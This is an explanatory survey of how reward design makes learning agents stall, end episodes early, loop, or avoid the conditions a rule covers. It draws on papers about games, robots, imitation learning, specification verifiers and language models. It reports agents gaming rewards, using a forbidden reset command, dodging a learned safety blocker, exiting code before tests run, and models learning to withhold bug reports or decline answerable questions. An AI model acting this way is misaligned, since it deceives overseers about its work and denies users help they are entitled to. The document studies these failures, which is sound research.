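An agent that does nothing may have misread the screen. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark for models that play games from images, describes how Qwen2.5-VL started a game, saw no enemies or obstacles, concluded that the game was over, and waited, even though it had no loss to avoid.

Stalling can also prevent a win. The agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) often threatened a weaker piece by moving one of its own back and forth between two squares, and some games it could have won ended in draws.

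Cautious play is harder to interpret. Mohan (2025), in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, trained an agent to play simulated tennis. An early version chose a block, the safest option, for 87% of its returns, which Mohan attributed to a penalty of 5 for each lost point. Yet the finished agent, whose penalty was only 1 per lost point, blocked 93–95% of its returns. In this simulator, before adjustments for factors such as fatigue, a blocked return wins the point outright 9% of the time and loses it 6% of the time, compared with 20% and 18% for an aggressive return. Blocking was a good strategy under the simulator's rules, and the agent won at least 98% of its test matches.

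### Removing the button

The simplest remedy is to remove the means of escape. *GameWorld* (2026), another benchmark, gives models that play Tetris eight actions, including "wait" but not pause. In the StarCraft case, the researchers changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. The hide-and-seek researchers added walls around the playground and a penalty for leaving it.

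Telling an agent not to take an action is a weaker safeguard than making the action unavailable. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes coding agents that played puzzle games and were told not to reset the game themselves, but occasionally found the reset command and used it.

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) removed the two menu buttons, Start and Select, from the actions available to an agent learning the opening of Pokémon Red. The agent had been opening menus pointlessly, and at one point had learned to save the game. Removing the buttons works for the three early tasks they study, the last of which is the first rival battle. Later in the game, the player needs the Start menu to clear the trees that block the road. A Tetris program without a start button would likewise never get past the title screen unless someone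 started the game for it. Murphy was reluctant to ban the button because it seemed to give the search more time in Bubble Bobble, and suggested letting playfun skip a turn instead.

Outside games, it can be useful to let an agent stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) adds a "quit" action to language-model agents that use software tools, so that they can stop when continuing looks unsafe. A designer who removes every way to stop in order to prevent stalling also removes this safety option.

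### Limiting and charging for time

Step limits stop a pause from lasting for ever, but if the limit ends the episode without recording a loss, the agent can still avoid losing by staying paused until then. The puzzle-game system reminds an agent to act when it has taken no action, and stops the run if this happens twice in a row. Its developers describe this as rare, but an agent can still end a run by doing nothing.

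An unfinished game also needs a rule for deciding who won. Mohan cut matches off at 750 steps to save memory and computing time, added a small penalty for not finishing, and awarded the match to whoever was ahead. This gave the leader a reason to prolong rallies, and the agent already earned 0.05 for every shot that kept a rally going. Matches averaged 464 to 592 steps in testing, which suggests that the agent didn't usually try to reach the cut-off.

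The Stratego researchers gave their agent a number r that rises from 0 to 1 as the game approaches an automatic draw. At test time, they replaced r with 1 − (1 − r)^α. With α = 2, a game halfway to a draw looks three-quarters of the way there. They did this to make the agent attack more readily, but it also means that the agent chooses its moves using an incorrect value of r.

Penalizing idleness directly reduces the incentive to stall. In PokeRL, the agent lost 0.1 after pressing the same button or standing still three times in a row, and a further 0.2 beyond five. This penalty and the removal of the menu buttons together cut the share of steps on which the agent did nothing from 28.4% to 7.5%, but the figures don't show how much each change contributed. Mudireddy and Patibandla had first tried penalties about ten times as large, and training collapsed. Waiting and repeated presses are sometimes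 correct, and their agent may still need a person to get it through text dialogues.

A per-step penalty for pausing may be too small to stop an agent from pausing forever. With a discount factor γ, a penalty of k per step adds up to k/(1 − γ) over an endless pause. For k = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the total is 10 points. If the penalty for losing is 20 points, the agent still does better to pause forever, and the designer has to raise k above 0.2 to change that. But if the penalty applies to every step, whether or not the agent is idle, an agent with little left to gain does better to end the game quickly, even by losing.

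## Ending the episode before the penalties arrive

A penalty on every step encourages an agent to finish quickly, but the penalty stops however the episode ends. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches either the customer's door, ten steps away, or an open stairwell, one step away. Reaching either ends the episode. If a delivery earns X points, the robot's return is X − 10 for going to the door and −1 for falling down the stairs, so delivering gives the higher return only if X is more than 9.

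The rule here is "if the run is still going, lose a point". The designer wanted the robot to remove that condition by delivering the parcel, but falling also removes it, nine steps sooner. Researchers call this tendency to favour any available ending *termination bias*.

Rewarding the robot for each step causes the opposite problem, *survival bias*. With +1 per step and a limit of 100 steps, the robot gets 100 by rolling up and down the corridor and 10 + X by delivering, so the delivery reward X has to be more than 90. The racing boat that circled for points instead of finishing had a similar incentive.

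A designer can correct termination bias by penalizing the fall. If the penalty is F points, the robot scores higher at the door than by falling when X + F is more than 9, so a delivery worth 5 points is enough once the penalty exceeds 4. This works because the penalty applies to the escape itself, whereas the cooking robot could avoid even heavier penalties by locking the door.

Even when the goal carries a large reward, an untrained robot can score better by falling down the stairs. With X = 20, a robot that knows the way scores 10 by delivering. One that wanders for 60 steps and finds the door on a third of its runs averages about −53, so falling immediately, which scores −1, is much better. Once the robot has learned to fall on its first step, it rarely travels far enough to discover the reward at the door.

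Irpan (2018), who worked on reinforcement learning at Google Brain, describes a case like this involving a coworker who was training an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended without a penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones were too hard to get, so the agent learned to walk out. The story is second-hand and Irpan had seen no video of it, but the arithmetic above is enough to explain the behavior.

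### How discounting changes the comparison

With a discount factor γ, the delivery has to pay more than

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ⁸

to beat the fall. Without discounting (γ = 1) this is 9. At +1 per step and with no time limit, the delivery has to pay more than γ/(1 − γ) to beat endless rolling.

| γ | Needed at −1 per step | Needed at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 14.2 | 9 |
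| 0.5 | 511 | 1 |

Lowering γ worsens termination bias because the delivery reward arrives at the tenth step and shrinks more than the penalties before it. It reduces survival bias because most of the reward from rolling around comes far in the future.

A time limit matters most when it is short. If the run stops after nine steps, the robot can't reach the door, so its best option is to fall, however large the reward for a delivery.

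### The zero after the last step

Nobody has to write down that a finished run is worth zero. Many agents learn a value for each state, an estimate of the return from that state onwards. In temporal-difference learning, a very common approach, the program moves the value of each state towards

reward + γ × (value of the next state).

After the last step there is no next state to value, so the program uses the reward alone, which amounts to valuing everything after the end at zero. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, notes that current software libraries generally do this and argues that the zero isn't neutral. If every ordinary step loses points, every ordinary state has a negative value, so zero is better than anything the agent can get by continuing.

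In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the action with the highest expected return. They define death as receiving no further observations, and show that the agent acts as if death were a state that gives zero reward for ever. The agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once if its rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever it can if they are always negative.

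Subtracting 1 from every reward is therefore enough to turn one agent into the other. A constant shift normally doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers every policy's return equally when all runs have the same length. But a run that ends early has 1 subtracted fewer times, so its return falls less.

Kobayashi tested such a shift on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to keep upright. The usual reward is positive, and Kobayashi made a negative version by subtracting 10, the most that a step can earn. The average scores over 12 training runs, on the scale of the original reward, were as follows:

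| Learning algorithm | Value after the end | Positive rewards | Negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on PPO | Zero | 5,500.9 | 35.6 |
| Based on PPO | Lowered | 8,002.7 | 6,019.9 |
| Based on SAC | Zero | 8,662.3 | 35.5 |
| Based on SAC | Lowered | 9,358.4 | 8,132.1 |

A score of 36 is about four steps' worth of reward. The task hadn't changed, but with negative rewards during the episode and zero reward after it ended, both algorithms learned to fail almost immediately.

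The "lowered" rows show Kobayashi's remedy, which deliberately undervalues every ending, but by less when the agent's situation is already steady as the run ends. Overvaluing a bad ending can stop the agent from searching for a better one, while undervaluing a good ending only makes it keep searching. The size of the reduction is a heuristic, and the reduction slowed learning in one reaching task.

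The same failure appeared on a real robot, a chain of five actuators hanging from a bar. The robot had to swing as far as possible with all its joints moving together. Its reward was always negative, and a run ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 amp. The robot learned to overload a motor as fast as possible when endings were valued at zero, but learned to swing when they were given the lowered value. Kobayashi also tried treating the ending like any other state, and the robot kept overloading its motors because nothing in the reward depended on current.

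A cut-off meant to protect the robot had become its quickest way to stop losing points. Each method had only three trials, but this is still much better evidence than an anecdote because the trials differed only in the value assigned to the episode's end.

### Imitation learners that loop or quit

Designers can usually see the sign of a reward they wrote themselves. The sign is less obvious in adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state and the action taken there, and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the expert. The agent earns more reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. Researchers use several formulas to turn D into a reward, shown here with base-10 logarithms:

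| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| log D | −1.00 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

All three rewards increase with D, so each is highest for the actions that look most like the expert's. But −log(1 − D) is positive and log D is negative at every step, no matter how well the agent imitates the expert.

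*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect of the always-positive formula in a world with a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes straight through to the goal, but the agent can step back from the midpoint to the start before going to the goal.

A fully trained discriminator gives the backward step almost no reward, since the expert never takes it. The step from start to midpoint makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's moves, so D is 1/2 and the step earns 0.30. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the step earns 0.48. With γ = 0.99, the return is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour.

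Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyzed a longer loop. They assumed a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for any other. An agent that stops just short of the goal and alternates between wrong and right actions forever outscores the expert whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618. Designers usually set γ close to 1.

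Kostrikov and colleagues also measured how much the bias alone can raise an imitator's score. They trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a discriminator that always returned 0.5, so the robot earned the same positive reward at every step and had no demonstrations to copy. It still reached about a third of the expert's score. A fall ends the run in this task, so an agent rewarded only for longer runs still has to learn to stay up.

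Their correction makes the discriminator judge the ending as well. They add a state that means "the run is over", in which the agent stays for ever, and the discriminator learns a reward for it, r_end. The return from the last step is then

r + γ r_end / (1 − γ)

instead of r. With γ = 0.99, r_end counts 99 times. If the expert's runs end at the goal, the over state looks like expert behaviour and an agent that loops for ever misses a large reward.

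They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another, using demonstrations people gave in virtual reality. With the always-positive formula, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With a learned reward for the over state, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) reduced the problem to two tests with three states each. The agent can move back and forth between two states until the tenth step, or enter the third state and end the run early. The reward is +1 per step in one test and −1 per step in the other, so the best policy continues to the tenth step in the first test and ends the run as soon as possible in the second. They trained each algorithm 15 times, in most cases on demonstrations of the best policy.

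Of three implementations of GAIL, a standard adversarial imitation algorithm, two matched the expert at +1 per step and did worse than random at −1, while the third did the opposite. A researcher who tested any of them only at the value where it did well could have concluded that it had learned from the demonstrations.

Another method in the comparison learns its reward from preferences between pairs of recorded segments. The program compared segments of equal length and did not account for some runs ending early. The learned reward stayed at its random starting values, and performance ranged from random to expert level depending on luck.

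### When a run can end in several ways

Kostrikov and colleagues represent the over state by setting one indicator to 1 and every other feature to 0, so it is the same after a success and after a disaster. Jena and colleagues object that this fails when a run can end in several ways. They compared reward formulas on five small grid tasks:

- In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the run.
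- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success.
- In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the run either way.
- In DistShift, touching lava ends the run, and so does reaching the goal.

The agents succeeded on the following shares of their test runs:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
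|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Fixed negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the over state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the always-positive formula, agents ran to the time limit in every task. In Empty, a fixed penalty per step was enough to produce perfect results, because agents could stop the penalties only by reaching the goal. The learned reward for the over state did worst in GoToDoor, where its score of 26% is about what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random.

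Jena and colleagues recommend the neutral formula, which penalizes steps that look unlike the expert's and rewards steps that look like them. With a perfect discriminator, an agent then can't score higher by looping or ending the episode early than by following the expert's route. The formula's measured lead over the always-negative one is small, since each percentage comes from 60 test runs and the difference between 97% and 93% is only two or three runs. The gap between 97% and 26% is far too large to be explained by a few runs, but Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the correction with a different learning algorithm, which may account for part of the gap.

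Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that agents trained with the neutral formula learn to end their runs early, before they have learned to imitate anything. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low almost everywhere and nearly every step earns a negative reward. Ending early does the most harm in tasks like hopping, where a good run is a long one. Jena and colleagues tested only tasks that the expert finishes within about ten steps, so their results don't show whether the neutral formula is safe in longer tasks.

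*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) instead lets the agent declare that it has finished. It adds a "Done" action to the end of every demonstration and stops a run when the agent uses it. This sped up training by cutting out the rest of each run. The agent can also end the run from any state, so the reward for "Done" has to depend on whether the task is complete. Jena and colleagues disabled the action in their own tests so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the other endings.

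### The Road Runner deaths

An often repeated example comes from the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed for points. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a blog post that takes examples from a popular list, describes an agent that killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives a different explanation. If the agent dies at the right moment, the game sends it back to repeat part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. The agent stays out of level 2, but this explanation involves no penalty for losing. Dying lets the agent spend longer in the part of the game where it scores more, so the case is closer to the circling boat than to the robot on the stairs.

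Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn the game without losing a life on level 1. A person watched the first four and a half hours of play and blocked fatal moves, then a network trained on those decisions took over. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new version of the trick, running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the coyote. The network didn't block this, apparently because the position looked unlike its training examples.

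The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the network. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. This made one way of escaping harder to use but did not change the difference in reward between the levels.

They also trained an agent without blocking any of its actions, but penalized it for dying by 15,000 points more than the best return it could earn. Dying was therefore never worthwhile, yet the agent never stopped dying altogether. In the table-tennis game Pong, they traced similar lapses to forgetting. An agent that avoids a mistake for long enough forgets what it learned about the penalty. They didn't repeat that test in Road Runner. Still, an agent's death doesn't show that it had an incentive to die, since agents also die when dying is plainly the worse option.

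### Time limits and current practice

Training programs usually stop a long run after a fixed number of steps, often just to save time. This cut-off does not mean the agent has succeeded or failed, and counting it as a real ending distorts the values the agent learns.

If an agent can earn 1 point per step forever, its position is worth 100 when γ = 0.99. If the program ends the run at random on one step in a hundred and counts the future as zero each time, the learned value falls to about 50. If the agent loses 1 point per step instead, the same cutoffs raise the learned value from −100 to about −50, so the position looks only half as bad as it is.

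The remedy is to keep using the estimated value of the next state when time runs out, and to use zero only when the task itself has ended. The learning program needs a signal that distinguishes the two cases, and Gymnasium, a standard toolkit of training environments, now reports them separately. In 2023 Kobayashi described the distinction as a recent development, and it is now normal practice. If the deadline is part of the task, as with a parcel due by six o'clock, zero is the right value, but the agent needs the remaining time as an input.

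Termination bias remains even when the program separates time limits from other endings, because a fall down the stairs is a real ending and the program still values what follows at zero. Giving every run the same length can avoid this. Suppose the delivery robot's runs all last 100 steps, and it loses a point per step until the parcel arrives. A robot that falls down the stairs and stays there finishes on −100, so it does better to deliver even if X is zero. The designer no longer has to guess a penalty for each kind of accident, but the training program spends much of its time simulating a robot that can't move.

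### Language models that stop early or run on

A language model ends its answer by producing an end marker, so the same arithmetic applies when developers train it with reinforcement learning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token, a word or piece of a word, subtracts 0.0005. A model that guesses immediately is right 20% of the time and earns about 0.2 on average. If it reasons for 2,000 tokens first, it is right 90% of the time but earns 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. Reasoning earns more than guessing only if the penalty is below 0.00035 per token, so a developer who sets it higher to curb rambling trains the model to guess.

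Answers can also grow too long without any reward for length. If a training method divides the penalty for a wrong answer evenly among the answer's tokens, each token in a 4,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a 400-token one. Training then discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones.

A maximum answer length works like the time limit on a robot's run. Counting every unfinished answer as wrong penalises sound reasoning that needed to be a little longer. Leaving unfinished answers out of training avoids this, but then the model receives no penalty for failing to finish.

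This arithmetic doesn't explain why the tic-tac-toe models typed "exit", since they weren't being trained and no penalties were accumulating. A coding model that makes its program exit before the tests run also stops early, but the fault remains in the code and just goes unreported.

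## Staying out of the situation in which a rule applies

An agent can also finish its task normally while avoiding the conditions that trigger a rule. This escape is hard to notice because the agent never breaks the rule, ends a run early or stops working.

Bacchiani's FrozenLake task, with its two equally good routes to the goal, is a small, clear example. One route crosses the "act" square and then visits "reset", as the rule requires, and the other goes around "act". In temporal logic the specification is

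F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset),

where F means "at some point" and G means "at every step".

Bacchiani's test treats "reset" as impossible, which turns the last clause into G ¬act, or "never step on act". The vacuity score is the share of a policy's successful runs, meaning those that satisfy the original formula, that also satisfy the changed one. If three of ten successful runs cross "act", the policy scores 0.7. A policy with no successful runs has no score.

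### A test from hardware verification

The test comes from model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of a hardware design for one that breaks a formula. If it finds one, it outputs that run as an example of what went wrong, but it gives no explanation for a pass. If an engineer ties a request line to zero by mistake, the formula "every request gets a grant" passes because no requests are ever made.

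In 1997, Ilan Beer and three colleagues at IBM, who estimated that about a fifth of specifications pass vacuously at first, published an efficient way to catch these passes. A vacuity checker alters the formula and checks the design again. In the example, replacing "grant" with "false" changes the rule to "no request ever arrives". If the design also passes this check, the condition in the original rule never occurred.

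Checking a circuit against a formula does not change the circuit, so a vacuous pass usually means that a person made a mistake. When an agent learns from the formula, training can produce the vacuous pass. An agent's behaviour can also vary from run to run, which is why Bacchiani's score is a proportion rather than a yes or no.

### Fifty runs for each reward

Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents with three different rewards, 50 times each:

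- a task reward, which ignores the formula
- a sparse reward, which arrives at the end of a run if the run satisfied the formula
- a shaped reward, which adds bonuses along the way for getting closer to satisfying it

The agent's state included the part of the formula it had yet to satisfy, so its policy could depend on whether it still had to visit "reset". Bacchiani's exact calculations confirmed that an agent that avoided "act" had an equally good alternative.

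To compare the rewards, Bacchiani took each policy's vacuity score and subtracted the average score of the other trained policies that satisfied the formula almost equally often and earned almost the same return.

| Reward | Average excess vacuity | 95% interval | Policies that avoided "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
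| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column follows from the published averages. Moves on this grid are deterministic, so each finished policy takes a single route and scores either 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports that 44 of the sparse-reward policies scored above their peers, and the other two averages then fit counts of 28 and 24. One task-only policy did not satisfy the formula and has no score.

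The task reward doesn't depend on "act", so 57% is roughly how often an agent misses that square when it has no effect on the reward. The sparse reward raised this to 88%, although it gives the same reward for both routes. This is probably because agents explore partly at random. An agent that crosses "act" gets no reward unless it also reaches "reset" before time runs out, whereas one that misses "act" only has to find the goal. Agents therefore start being rewarded sooner on the route that avoids "act", and they have no reason to switch later. The shaped reward also changes when the agent reaches "reset", which would reduce this advantage.

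Bacchiani checked the result by making the rewards ten times larger or smaller, changing the learning rate and using a second learning algorithm. These checks make a fluke unlikely, but the finding still comes from one rule on one map. The sparse reward also has weaknesses besides avoidance. In two harder grid tasks, it never produced a policy that satisfied the formula, even after two million episodes in some checks, while the shaped reward produced one in every run.

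### Why retraining on a weaker rule can mislead

A researcher might test whether a clause influenced training by weakening it, training another agent and comparing the two agents. Bacchiani gives a short proof that this test can be misleading.

If a policy always satisfies a strong formula, it also always satisfies any weaker formula that the strong one implies. When a sparse reward is given for satisfying the formula, that policy earns the maximum reward in both cases, so it is optimal under both formulas. In FrozenLake, deleting the reset clause leaves both routes optimal, so a difference between the two agents may be due to which route each found first.

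The proof extends to the shaped reward. Its bonus at each step is the change in a quantity Φ that measures how close the run is to satisfying the formula. Over a whole run the intermediate values cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). The starting value doesn't depend on the policy, and the final value depends only on whether the run satisfied the formula. The expected return is therefore

c + k × (probability of satisfying the formula),

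with k greater than zero, and the best policies are the same as under the sparse reward.

The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the strong formula with certainty. On slippery ice, where the agent sometimes slides the wrong way, there may be no such policy, and weakening a clause can then change which policy is best.

The theorem is also consistent with a rule influencing training. Bacchiani trained one group of 50 agents to visit "act" and another to avoid it, which no single policy can do at once. Every agent learned the objective it was trained on. A statistic measuring the difference between the places the two groups visited was 0.618, and chance variation between runs would rarely push it above 0.026.

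Weakening a clause often fails simply because weakening another has the same result, so retraining cannot show which one mattered. Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications containing 4,526 parts that a researcher might weaken. Only 631 passed basic checks of the wording, and most of the rest had this problem.

### When staying away does no harm

Bacchiani's version of Taxi, another standard toy problem, gives the agent 22 steps to collect a passenger and drop them off. An agent that sets off a maintenance warning also has to visit the maintenance location before the run ends. Bacchiani trained five agents on each of the three rewards. All 15 delivered the passenger, and none ever set off the warning.

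Bacchiani attributes this to the environment and advises designers not to attribute such behaviour to the reward. The 15 matching results make an effect of the reward unlikely, but they can't show whether the map left too little time to comply or only made complying inconvenient.

Whether avoiding the warning is a problem depends on what the warning stands for. Avoiding a pothole is good driving, but if the warning stands for a dashboard light, avoiding it leaves passengers riding in an unserviced taxi. Bacchiani's OfficeWorld task is an easier case. Its agents deliver coffee and mail, and the rule only requires them to stay off the decorations, which the map lets them do without any disadvantage.

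Hardware engineers have the same difficulty deciding which vacuous passes matter. A vacuity checker flags some passes that users find highly informative and others that they dismiss as meaningless, as Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*.

It also matters whether the trigger can occur without the agent. In FrozenLake, only the agent can step on "act". If "act" stood for switching on a heater and people could switch it on too, the agent would sooner or later begin a run with a reset already due. Its record of perfect runs would not indicate what it would do then.

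Bacchiani recommends choosing the policy that exercises the clause and adding tests that force the trigger. The tests are the better advice because they measure compliance directly: a designer can start the agent on "act" and watch whether it goes to "reset". Choosing the agent that crosses "act" makes sense only if crossing it does no harm.

In some environments, an agent cannot avoid triggering the rule. In a simulated water tank, the controller has to open and close a valve to keep the level within bounds, and stay in the new mode for a while after each switch. Agents trained on the formula satisfied it almost every time, with a vacuity score of 0. The same audit covers agents that can disable an interruption button or act while their supervisor is away.

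All these worlds are small, and much of the method depends on that. Bacchiani calculates the best return and the lowest possible vacuity score exactly, which isn't feasible for a car or a language model. One can still estimate the score by sampling runs, but this takes many runs when the trigger is rare. If a policy meets the trigger in one successful run in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 successful runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

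Small worlds also leave out one way that avoidance can spread. Bacchiani's agents store a separate value for each situation, so updating the value of one square doesn't change the values of others until the agent passes through them. A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so learning to avoid one can make it avoid others.

### Specifications that cover no inputs

The language models in *SpecRL*, which write specifications for existing programs, can also keep a rule from applying. A specification with the precondition "requires false" covers no inputs, so the verifier accepts it for any program.

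*SpecRL* gives a reward of 0.05 for output that contains usable code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, and another 0.30 if the specification passes verification. The specification can receive up to 0.50 more for rejecting wrong outputs in tests. Each test pairs an input with an output that the program can't produce, such as the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 with 100 as its largest number.

Without the rule that gives empty specifications zero reward, an empty specification would earn 0.50 despite rejecting no tests. A serious attempt that fails verification earns only 0.20. On the harder test set, the largest starting model passed verification on about 5% of attempts. At that rate, a serious attempt earns at most 0.24 on average, even if every specification that passes verification also passes all the tests. Without the rule, a model early in training would therefore earn more by writing empty specifications.

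The zero applies only to specifications that are completely empty, but a precondition can also be too narrow. One example program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty, and a model can write "requires a.Length > 0" to exclude the empty list. The verifier accepts this too. The tests penalise it because they pair an empty list with the impossible output 99, which a specification that doesn't cover empty lists can't reject.

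In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the reward for tests lowered the share of tests that the model's specifications rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the verification reward instead raised the share to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before any reinforcement learning. Both trials still gave empty specifications a reward of zero, so they don't show how often a model would otherwise have used that loophole.

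### Verdicts that need no proof

A model can also avoid the rule "if you report a bug, prove it" by reporting no bugs. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model of 3 billion parameters to judge whether short Python programs were buggy. The model earned r points for calling a program buggy only if it gave an input on which the program failed. It earned 0.3 points for calling a program correct, without any check.

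Before this training, 73.5% of the model's proofs worked, so an attempt earned 0.735r on average. The table shows the results after 100 training steps, with one run for each reward.

| Reward for a working proof | Average value of an attempt | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.285 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 0.375 | 39% | 97% |
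| 0.817 | 0.60 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 0.90 | 93% | 45% |

With a reward of 0.388, an attempt earned slightly less on average than the 0.3 points for "correct", and within 20 steps the model had stopped reporting bugs. With 0.51, attempts earned more than "correct", but bug reports still fell to zero before partly recovering. Half of the training programs were correct, and learning to say "correct" about those made the model say it about buggy ones too. At the highest reward, learning to report bugs made the model call more than half of the correct programs buggy.

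A model that stops reporting a problem may still represent it internally. In a logic task with the same reward structure, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning. In ten models that later stopped giving the verdict that needed proof, the classifier still ranked a random pair of cases correctly 92–99% of the time.

### Penalties for wrong answers

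Developers who want a language model to stop making things up can give it 1 point for a right answer, subtract λ points for a wrong one and give 0 for "I don't know". The penalty applies only to models that answer. An answer that is right with probability q earns

q − λ(1 − q)

on average, so answering pays only when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This is the payoff inequality again, with the forgone point as the price of escape. With λ = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 9 when it is more than 90% likely.

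Up to that threshold, the developer intends to reward avoidance. Avoidance becomes a failure when the model declines questions it would get right.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, varied the reward for "I don't know" while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents:

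| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When declining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, the model almost never declined. Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 increased refusals by 8.6 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. When the reward was raised again to +0.5, most of the additional refusals replaced right answers. The model was responding to the reward as written, since at +0.5 answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

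On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with a reward of 0 declined to answer 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with a reward of −1 got nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues also taught a model by example, giving it "I don't know" as the correct response to questions it had failed on 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model then declined to answer 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with a reward of 0 declined only 2.7%.

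Raising the penalty produces a similar collapse under reinforcement learning. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on the GSM8K problems. It was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so by the formula above, answering everything stops paying once λ exceeds 2.34. They trained it with penalties on both sides of that value:

| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems declined after training |
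|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With λ = 2.93, the model should have gained by declining every question. It kept answering because its accuracy rose past 75% within 40 training steps, before it had learned to decline. With λ = 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77–80%, well short of 90%, and it stopped answering.

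Before training, the model solved some of the test problems in all eight attempts. Answering them would almost certainly have been worthwhile at any of these penalties, but with λ = 9.38, the trained model declined all of them.

### How refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. In one of its simulations, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5 (the penalty λ). The model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, so answering an easy question is worth 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one −3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But if training mainly changes the model's general willingness to answer, the hard questions lower it more than seven times as strongly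 as the easy ones raise it.

To see whether hard questions have this effect on a real model, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions that it usually got right and others that it usually got wrong. The model had to begin with a token that meant either "answer" or "decline", which let them read off the exact probability that it would answer. They then measured this on 500 new questions of the easier sort:

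- Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, in all three runs.
- When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.
- When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000.

The control is the strongest evidence here. The penalties for questions the model couldn't answer had taught it to decline questions it could.

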